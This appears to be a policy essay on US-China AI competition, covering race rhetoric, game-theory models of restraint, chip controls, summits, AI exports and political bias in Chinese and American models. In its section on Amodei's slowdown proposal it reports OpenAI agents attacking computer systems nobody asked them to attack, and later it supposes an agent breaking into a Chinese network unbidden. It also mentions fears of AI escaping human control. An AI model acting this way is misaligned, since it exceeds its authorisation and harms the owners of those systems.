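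The evidence on Chinese companies has changed since then. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The same article suggests that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but are less focused on superintelligence. The claim that China is racing towards very powerful AI is therefore better supported than it was in early 2025, though American pressure may be one reason for the change, as Ó hÉigeartaigh feared.

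American talk of dominance might provoke a Chinese attack. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. The report warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they believed American companies were close to human-level AI. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think its chance to act was running out. This scenario has no precedent in AI, and Chinese leaders would presumably rely more on intelligence about American models than on speeches.

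Some evidence suggests that race language doesn't shut out caution. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The Trump administration, which had promised to win the race, also hosted an agreement in September 2026 in which AI companies promised to police themselves. Because the agreement was voluntary, it doesn't show that the administration would accept safety rules that slow American companies down.

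### The argument that the race is real

Some writers defend race language because they think it is accurate. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two "barely controlled" AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Ferguson sees only financial and physical limits on these races and little sign of an arms control agreement. American chip controls, the military uses of AI and China's ambition to lead all support the view that the rivalry is serious. If it is, avoiding the word "race" could leave voters and officials poorly prepared.

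This is a good answer to the claim that rivalry exists only in speeches. But "race" also implies a finish line and a winner who gains something lasting, which Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes. In 2025, the most popular model among users of the programming tool Cursor changed nearly every month. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. If customers can switch so easily, a company that leads today may gain little from that lead next year.

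Market data can't settle whether the AI race will have a lasting winner, because people who expect one are mostly thinking of future AI that improves itself. If each model helps build a better one, a small lead could grow. The best evidence for this would be a gap that keeps widening as AI does more of the research. So far the American lead has remained a matter of months, and it doesn't yet look impossible to close.

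The word also leaves unclear what the two countries are competing for. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A military lead would matter only if it were large, it lasted long enough to use and the other side had no defence. In a 2025 article in *Geopolitics*, Stefka Schmid and colleagues proposed calling the competition a geopolitical innovation race instead of an arms race. Their term is more precise, since most of the spending is commercial, but it keeps the idea of a race.

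### China in the dispute over slowing AI down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

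Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expected the Chinese projects to take greater safety risks and feared that China could dominate democracies with weapons such as AI-driven drones.

Amodei wrote that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Chinese models trail by only about seven months on average, so under his limit on the slowdown, democracies can't gain even one extra year by slowing down alone. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or a longer American lead. This may help explain why he combines the slowdown with tighter chip controls, although he supported such controls before he proposed the slowdown.

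In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Two such waits would take four to six months, which is within the average American lead, but three 90-day waits would take about nine months and exceed it. This calculation assumes that China keeps its pace and that the companies can't make up any of the lost time.

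Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, opposed both proposals. In September he told the companies they were free to slow down by themselves, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He objected to suspending competition law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval system in place of product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

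After the second essay, Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which large companies shape rules to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules but that companies making many small, specialised models can't (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). This concern is reasonable if the law covers all models, but much weaker if it covers only frontier models, which small companies can't afford to build. Safety advocates reply that small models can also be dangerous, especially when users can download and modify them.

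Sacks's main objections concerned American business, even though he had said a year earlier that the country must win the race. Other critics focused on China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, praised Trump for presenting AI as a contest with a winner. The headline treats caution as defeat, because it counts a slowdown as a benefit to China regardless of how long it would last or how much it would improve safety. Amodei had already tried to answer this objection by limiting the proposed slowdown to the size of the American lead.

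Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a better model would lead to military domination. He also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Chinese state. This second criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei also warned that Chinese projects might lose control of their models. The first is stronger, because winning a war with drones also takes factories, minerals and trained soldiers.

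The appeal to China made the proposal easier to defend in Washington but harder for Beijing to accept. In his first essay, Amodei had asked the US government to deny China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility within two days. In November, Amodei still wanted both export controls and coordination with China on safety, and he welcomed a new US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents.

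## How one side's measures prompt the other's

Some American and Chinese measures on AI are clearly responses to each other, because officials said so or one step came a day after the other. Others only look like responses, such as China's drive to make its own chips, which began years before the American controls that people often blame for it. In late 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI risks and incidents, but they describe the agreement differently.

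### The security dilemma and its rival

No higher authority can make the United States and China keep their promises, so each looks after its own safety. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, even if it means no harm. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built up its own fleet before the First World War, the British saw it as a threat and often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies were.

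AI creates a similar problem. A model that finds weak points in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and nobody can tell from the model which one the government intends.

Jervis argued that the dilemma is much worse when leaders don't understand it. A government that knows its own arms are defensive may assume that other countries know this too. It then treats any objection as a sign of aggression, because it believes an innocent country would have nothing to fear. US Secretary of State Dean Acheson reasoned this way in 1949, when he told senators that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty must have a guilty conscience.

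The rival account is the deterrence model, in which firmness stops an ambitious state and restraint encourages it to take more. Its standard example is British policy towards Hitler in the 1930s. Jervis accepted this example and thought that people who worry about the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for a frightened country. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, policies fail because of misperception in both models. A government expects its policy to make the other side give way, but it backfires. The models differ on whether threats or concessions are more likely to backfire.

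Choosing between the models is difficult because a frightened country and an ambitious one may take the same steps, such as building chip factories and funding military AI. Pressure would make the frightened country more dangerous but might restrain the ambitious one.

### A two-state game

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 4 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Each state does best when both restrain, so it has reason to race only if it fears the other will.

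Let p be the chance, in one state's opinion, that the other will restrain. The expected values are:

- Restraining: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p
- Racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Let p be the probability a state assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then the better choice when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, so p must be above one half. At p = 0.6, the expected value is 2.8 for restraint and 2.6 for racing. At p = 0.4, it is 2.2 for restraint and 2.4 for racing. A hostile speech that lowers p from 0.6 to 0.4 could therefore start a race that neither state wants. As Jervis noted, even a state that only says it distrusts its rival can make a race more likely, because it gives the rival a reason to expect it to race.

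If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. That is always one point more than restraining, so rhetoric no longer affects the choice. Restraint can still make sense if the states play this game repeatedly, because a state that cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later. But people who expect the first self-improving AI to settle the contest for good don't expect another round.

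A third version reflects the fear that racing could end in disaster for everyone. Racing alone is still worth 5, but if both sides race, each gets 0. Racing is now worth 5p, so restraint is the better choice only when p is below one half. If one side promises restraint, the other is more tempted to race, whereas a believable threat to race may make the other side back down. Game theorists call this game Chicken, and the deterrence model follows the same logic.

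| Game | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Race alone | Restraint pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | p is above 1/2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Never, if played once |
| Chicken | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 | p is below 1/2 |

Nobody knows the real payoffs, and much of the disagreement about AI policy is about what they are. The harm from falling behind is especially important. If restraining alone is worth 0 instead of 1 in the first game, restraint is the better choice only when p is above two thirds, so a state that feels vulnerable needs more trust before it will hold back. Jervis saw this in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought one would almost certainly be catastrophic. Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down only as much as the American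 lead allows follows the same reasoning, because restraint risks little while the lead lasts.

### How a rival's progress affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The first team to finish wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds a rival's success. At the highest level of enmity in the model, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

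They found that less enmity always reduces the risk, because teams that mind losing less have less reason to skip precautions. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. For two teams at full enmity, when skill can matter as much as caution, their equations give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any team's capability and 67% if both know both. At half that enmity, the chances fall to zero and 42%.

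In this model, knowing a rival's position is dangerous mainly when the race is close. A leader who sees a rival just behind cuts precautions to stay in front, while one with a long lead can be careful. Published rankings that put Chinese models only months behind could therefore make American companies less careful. This effect would be weaker if a narrow lead doesn't decide much, which may be the case, since the top models have often changed places so far. A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds this factor by varying how much a small lead matters.

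The result doesn't necessarily contradict Jervis's view that inspections make cooperation easier, because checking whether a rival is keeping its promises is different from revealing how close it is to winning. Armstrong and his co-authors also acknowledged that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

### Chip controls and Chinese self-reliance

China's campaign to make its own chips began before the American chip controls of October 2022, although the sequence people cite most often puts the controls first. China's Big Fund for chips already existed by then, and the Made in China 2025 plan, issued in 2015, set a target of making 70% of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. China also had an early warning of its dependence in April 2018, when the US Commerce Department cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American parts and ZTE stopped its main operations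 within a month.

The 2022 US export controls were partly a response to China's military use of advanced computing, so each government can start its account of events with something the other did.

| First step | Later step | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
| China's military use of advanced computing | US chip controls, October 2022 | Response: US officials gave this reason |
| US chip controls, October 2022 | New round of China's Big Fund, May 2024 | Sequence only: the fund dates from 2014 |
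| Wider US chip controls, 2 December 2024 | China bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 December 2024 | Response: China's commerce ministry complained about US export controls the same day |
| US blacklist extended to subsidiaries, September 2025 | China widens rare earth controls, October 2025 | Probable response: a truce in November suspended both |

China may have had several reasons for a single measure. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), for example, attributes China's 2025 rare earth controls to American tariffs.

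The October 2022 controls probably made an existing policy more urgent. Five months later, in March 2023, Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". MERICS's findings on self-reliance also support this interpretation.

Cases where Washington loosens its controls are a better test of the two models. In July 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip it had designed for China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and the Financial Times reported that some Chinese leaders had found the remark insulting. Regulators publicly cited security concerns, and they may also have wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers.

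Neither model predicts this very well. If China were only frightened, looser controls should have reassured it, and if it were only taking advantage, it should have bought as many chips as it could. The episode suggests that rhetoric can undermine a concession. The effect of looser rules in 2026 was also uncertain. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing* that the chips Washington had licensed were still not moving, although Rhodium Group described Nvidia's H200 as easier to buy that month.

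The 2022 controls were meant to deny China a capability. They are a poor example of deterrence, because Washington didn't offer to lift them if China changed its behaviour. The measures of autumn 2025 worked more like bargaining, since each government suspended its rule when the other did.

### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute between the US and China is about companies distilling competitors' models.

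On 8 September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, and alleged that the Chinese government knew about it (China Economic Review, *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

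China's commerce ministry explicitly answered the American announcement the next day, though only in words. It called distillation a normal practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It accused Washington of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to act against Chinese AI companies.

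Both accusations of copying could be true, but they aren't equivalent. American companies with closed models generally forbid customers to use the outputs to build competing models. Many Chinese developers publish their models under licences that allow it, as DeepSeek did with R1. American use of Chinese models undermines the idea that distillation is in itself an attack, but it doesn't refute the charge that Chinese companies broke American companies' terms of use. Such breaches are usually commercial matters, though, and governments rarely treat them as threats to national security.

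The claim about the Chinese government is the most serious for relations between the two countries because it turns a dispute between companies into one between states. Even if officials knew about the copying, that wouldn't show that they ordered it.

If competitors can use distillation to quickly copy part of a new model's abilities, building that model first is worth less, which could make restraint more attractive. But the leading company may respond by limiting access to its models, which Chinese officials could take as further evidence of an American attempt to monopolise AI.

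The two governments kept talking despite the accusations. In the same statement, the commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" and noted that the two leaders had already agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Xi arrived in the United States two weeks later.

### The leaders' meetings of 2026

In 2026, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Stan reported that they discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing. Before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI down was unlikely, but that the two countries had a chance to cooperate on AI's most dangerous risks.

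The September summit produced a smaller agreement of this kind. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

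*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. It was the first only of Trump's second term, since officials from both countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The 2024 talks didn't lead to regular meetings, so the new dialogue could also lapse.

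The two governments announced the September agreement in nearly identical words, except for the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese statement, however, calls it AI. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the new channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

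A channel could be useful even if the countries keep racing. Suppose an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network without being told to. Chinese officials might take this for an American attack, and a quick explanation could keep them from retaliating. The channel could also raise trust over time. Jervis recommended dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other cooperates and loses little if the other doesn't. Reporting minor incidents could be one such step.

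But a communication channel works only if both sides use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called them "minimum guardrails" and reported that Washington had tightened its limits on AI chip exports just before the meeting. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), from the same day, suggests that any guardrails Trump had in mind were narrow.

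Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This official Chinese account presents the idea as Xi's proposal. It doesn't mention guardrails or report that Trump accepted the proposal.

The day after the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention military decisions, and Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The leaders may have agreed to this in private, but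 the only public evidence is Bessent's description.

A similar but better documented promise dates from November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so in writing. Bessent's version covers far more decisions but is much vaguer. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how it would work. Even a written promise would be hard to check, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a target carefully or approved whatever the software suggested.

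## The models, chips and data centres offered to other countries

The United States mainly offers other countries advanced chips, cloud services and closed models, while China offers open-weight models, cheap chatbots and Huawei equipment. Each government has a new scheme for spreading its country's AI abroad, but neither had produced much by late 2026. Developers worldwide download Chinese open-weight models slightly more than American ones, but chatbot users rely heavily on Chinese AI in only a few countries.

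### The American exports programme

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department launched it in October. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the programme aims to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from "foreign adversaries". Officials now call it the American SI Exports Program because Trump has renamed AI "super intelligence".

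The programme promotes "full-stack" packages, sets of products that together make a working AI system. A group of companies has to offer hardware, data preparation, models, security and applications. The software company Salesforce, for example, sells AI agents that use its own and other companies' models and run on its own cloud platform, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

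Companies could apply to the AI exports program from April to June 2026, and they submitted 78 applications. The Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November, almost sixteen months after Trump's order. In March, *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (Axios, 2026) had already described the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

American diplomats will now show foreign governments a "menu" of the chosen packages. Groups with packages on it get faster export reviews, priority help from US officials and referrals for federal financing. In July, the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) said only that packages "may" receive this support. On 30 November, a second phase opened for companies that want help with a single deal and don't offer a full package.

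Listing a package doesn't mean that anyone has bought it. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The second phase may increase this risk, because a company can apply once it has a buyer. Export totals alone can't show whether the programme works. A better test would be whether it wins sales in countries that American companies had neglected or where a Chinese bid was ahead.

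### Chips for the Gulf states

The largest American agreements are with Gulf states, which have money and energy but can't buy the best chips without the US government's permission. Trump announced AI deals there in May 2025, including a plan for a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. In November 2025, the Commerce Department agreed to let G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a Saudi state company, each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

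A year later, Qatar got a much higher limit. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allows up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company, QAI, can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The buyers must control who can enter the buildings or use the chips remotely, and check who their customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor whether they comply.

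American companies would operate two thirds of the chips in Qatar. Reuters reported a similar split in May 2025 for a draft agreement with the UAE, under which G42 would get a fifth of 500,000 chips a year. These numbers are upper limits, and a country may buy far fewer chips if it can't build data centres quickly enough.

Washington also appears to reward political support with easier access to chips. A headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) links looser chip limits for the UAE to its support in the Iran conflict.

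Most other countries use American AI through cloud services, which saves them from paying for a data centre. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. American rules can favour these companies over local ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report on their chips.

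Access to closed models can also stop suddenly, as it did in 2026 when the US government shut off Anthropic's latest models for 18 days, according to Lawfare.

### Chinese models, prices and equipment

China's most successful AI export is its open-weight models, especially Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* credits DeepSeek's spread to this licence and its free chatbot, which together removed the cost and technical difficulty of trying advanced AI.

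Chinese companies also charge little to run the models for customers. In late 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million tokens (pieces of words) generated by its main model, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. But a low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per task, because some models need more tokens or more attempts. In September 2025, CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar results and found that a smaller OpenAI model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best.

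Chinese companies sell complete systems too. *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes "AI in a box" packages that reportedly combine Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-made models for buyers with less technical skill. The American exports programme offers much the same combination.

Huawei can't supply many chips abroad because Chinese customers already want more than it can produce. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use up to 3,000 Huawei AI processors. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later, and Huawei said it had not sold the chips in Malaysia.

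The shortage of Chinese chips matters less for the spread of Chinese models, because the open-weight ones also run on American chips. Amazon and Microsoft offer some of them on their clouds. A bank in Brazil could run Qwen on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre, and the United States and China would both count it as a user of their technology.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's diplomatic scheme is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that WAICO had 38 founding members by November, but that only China had ratified the agreement and the organisation wasn't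 yet fully operating.

WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its first priority is to help developing countries build AI skills through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It also plans to match countries that need AI with suppliers and to support the United Nations' work on AI. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that at a UN meeting shortly before the signing, Chinese officials presented China's cheap open models as a public good that could reduce inequality, while American officials argued that heavy regulation would hold back progress.

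WAICO's members are mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members in August had nearly half the world's population. By UN population figures, the share is about 40%, and China accounts for more than two fifths of that. Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are members, but the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar weren't on the August list.

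Of the five countries that now need American licences for advanced chips, Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia belong to WAICO, while Singapore and Thailand don't. Washington says it requires the licences because chips might be diverted, and it applies the requirement to non-members too, so the overlap doesn't show that it is punishing countries for joining.

### How much other countries use Chinese models

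Three datasets measure different kinds of use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) traces downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. *State of AI* (Malika Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 100 trillion tokens that developers sent through OpenRouter. Microsoft (2026) estimated which chatbots people use in each country, and the table uses the Microsoft shares listed in EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*.

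| What was measured | Result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, year to August 2025 | Chinese models 17.1%, American models 15.8% | What people do after downloading |
| Tokens sent through OpenRouter, year to November 2025 | Chinese open-weight models about 13% on average, near 30% in some weeks | Chatbot users, and companies that buy directly or run their own models |
| DeepSeek's share of chatbot use, end of 2025 | China 89%, Belarus 56%, Cuba 49%, Russia about 43% | Other Chinese models, and Chinese models inside other products |

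A download only shows that a computer fetched a copy of the model. If a bank downloads Qwen once and uses it to answer five million customers, that counts as one download. If a developer's testing software fetches a fresh copy every night, that counts as 365 downloads a year, even if nobody uses the model. Small models also get more downloads because they run on ordinary computers. Many users in China download from other sites, so Hugging Face doesn't count those downloads. The 17.1% figure shows that Chinese models are popular with developers, but not how many people use them.

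Adapted models, which developers build from existing ones, are better evidence of use because adapting a model takes work. Stanford researchers found that 63% of the adapted models that appeared on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. But many adapted models are experiments that only their developers run.

DeepSeek's chatbot has its highest market share where American chatbots are hard to get. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, Belarus, Cuba or Iran. In many countries, DeepSeek's share is also associated with being the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese makers, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. Its high share in these countries is therefore weak evidence that people would pick it if they had a free choice.

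Africa is a better test, because American chatbots are available in most of the continent. DeepSeek had roughly 11% to 14% of AI users in countries such as Ethiopia, Uganda and Niger, and Microsoft says promotion and partnerships with companies such as Huawei helped it there. AI users are still a small part of the population. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.2% of working-age people in the global South used AI, compared with 28.8% in the North, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Microsoft report. If DeepSeek had 12% of users in a country at the Southern average, about 2% of working-age people there would be using it.

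Microsoft's method has its own weaknesses. Its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* explains that the method starts with data from the company's own products and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The adjustment is probably least reliable in poor countries, where most people go online by phone and few use Windows. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek. Web traffic, which the OECD used in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, offers a partial check, but it misses apps and models built into other companies' products.

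American chatbots are also spreading abroad. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's user base is becoming more global, so Chinese AI can grow without American companies losing users.

Some organisations choose Chinese models even when American ones are available to them. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the American company relied heavily on Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. A month later, Singapore's national AI programme released a Qwen-based version of Sea-Lion, its model for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions had used models from Meta and Google.

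### Access to data and the cost of switching

A country that supplies AI to others can gain influence through technical standards, the difficulty of switching suppliers, access to users' data, the views in a model's answers, and training or finance that comes with the product. The strength of each depends on what the customer bought.

Data privacy is mainly a concern with chatbots and cloud services. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app in January 2025, and South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' information to companies in China and the United States without their consent. Australia, Germany and the United States have also tried to limit its use. American chatbots collect the same kind of information from foreign users, and American authorities have legal ways to demand it.

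If a hospital downloads DeepSeek's model and runs it on its own computers, the model doesn't send patients' records to DeepSeek, though the hospital still has to check the software it uses to run the model. A ban on the app therefore addresses different risks from a ban on the model, but many public debates treat the two as the same.

Supporters of the American programme put more weight on standards. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *America has a plan to win the AI export race* argues that switching costs rise over time and that the rules built into a system tend to outlast the first contract. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* predicts that American standards will spread with American products. For China, SESEC asks whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice.

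This argument is convincing for chips and data centres. Programmers write AI software for a particular maker's chips, and moving it from Nvidia's system to Huawei's can take months of work. A government that has spent billions on one kind of data centre will probably buy compatible equipment for years.

Customer lock-in is much weaker for models. Many companies, including DeepSeek, accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, so a developer can sometimes change models by editing a few lines of code. Testing the new model takes longer, and customers who have adapted a model to their own data have to repeat that work. But customers still change models far more often than they replace data centres, as the quick turnover among popular models on OpenRouter and Cursor suggests.

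### Political views in models' answers

Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers have to test their models on politically sensitive questions before release. A Chinese model used abroad can therefore give answers shaped by the Chinese government, even when no Chinese company runs it.

CAISI tested for this in its September 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It asked them and several American models questions in English and Chinese about Chinese Communist Party claims that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. DeepSeek's models repeated such claims four times as often as the American ones. This is good evidence of a difference, but CAISI belongs to a rival government, chose which claims to test, and didn't run a matching test for misleading claims by the US government.

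Independent researchers have found a similar gap. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%.

Pan and Xu also examined where the censorship comes from. A Chinese model might avoid a subject because its developer trained it to, or because most of the relevant text was already missing from the Chinese internet it learned from. The Chinese models still censored more than the American models in English, where plenty of uncensored text exists, which suggests that developers' choices account for part of the gap.

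American models also answer differently depending on the language of the question. In 2025 the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, asked five popular chatbots about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It found that the four American ones also sometimes repeated the Chinese government's positions, especially when asked in Chinese. A country that buys only American models therefore doesn't entirely avoid Chinese state influence.

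Many models refuse to give opinions when asked directly, so Maarten Buyl and colleagues tested them indirectly in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024). They asked models in English and Chinese to describe thousands of political figures, then had the models judge how favourable each description was. Descriptions of critics of China's government were more favourable in English than in Chinese, even when they came from the same model. Western models also described people associated with liberal values, such as human rights, more favourably than Chinese models did. No model in the study was neutral, and a buyer in Egypt or Indonesia might not share the American models' leanings.

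American officials also try to influence the output of AI models. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are "ideologically neutral", and his administration decides what counts as neutral. The order is much narrower than China's rules because it covers only government purchases. But companies that supply the US government also sell models abroad and may not want to maintain a separate version for it, so the order could also affect the models other countries use.

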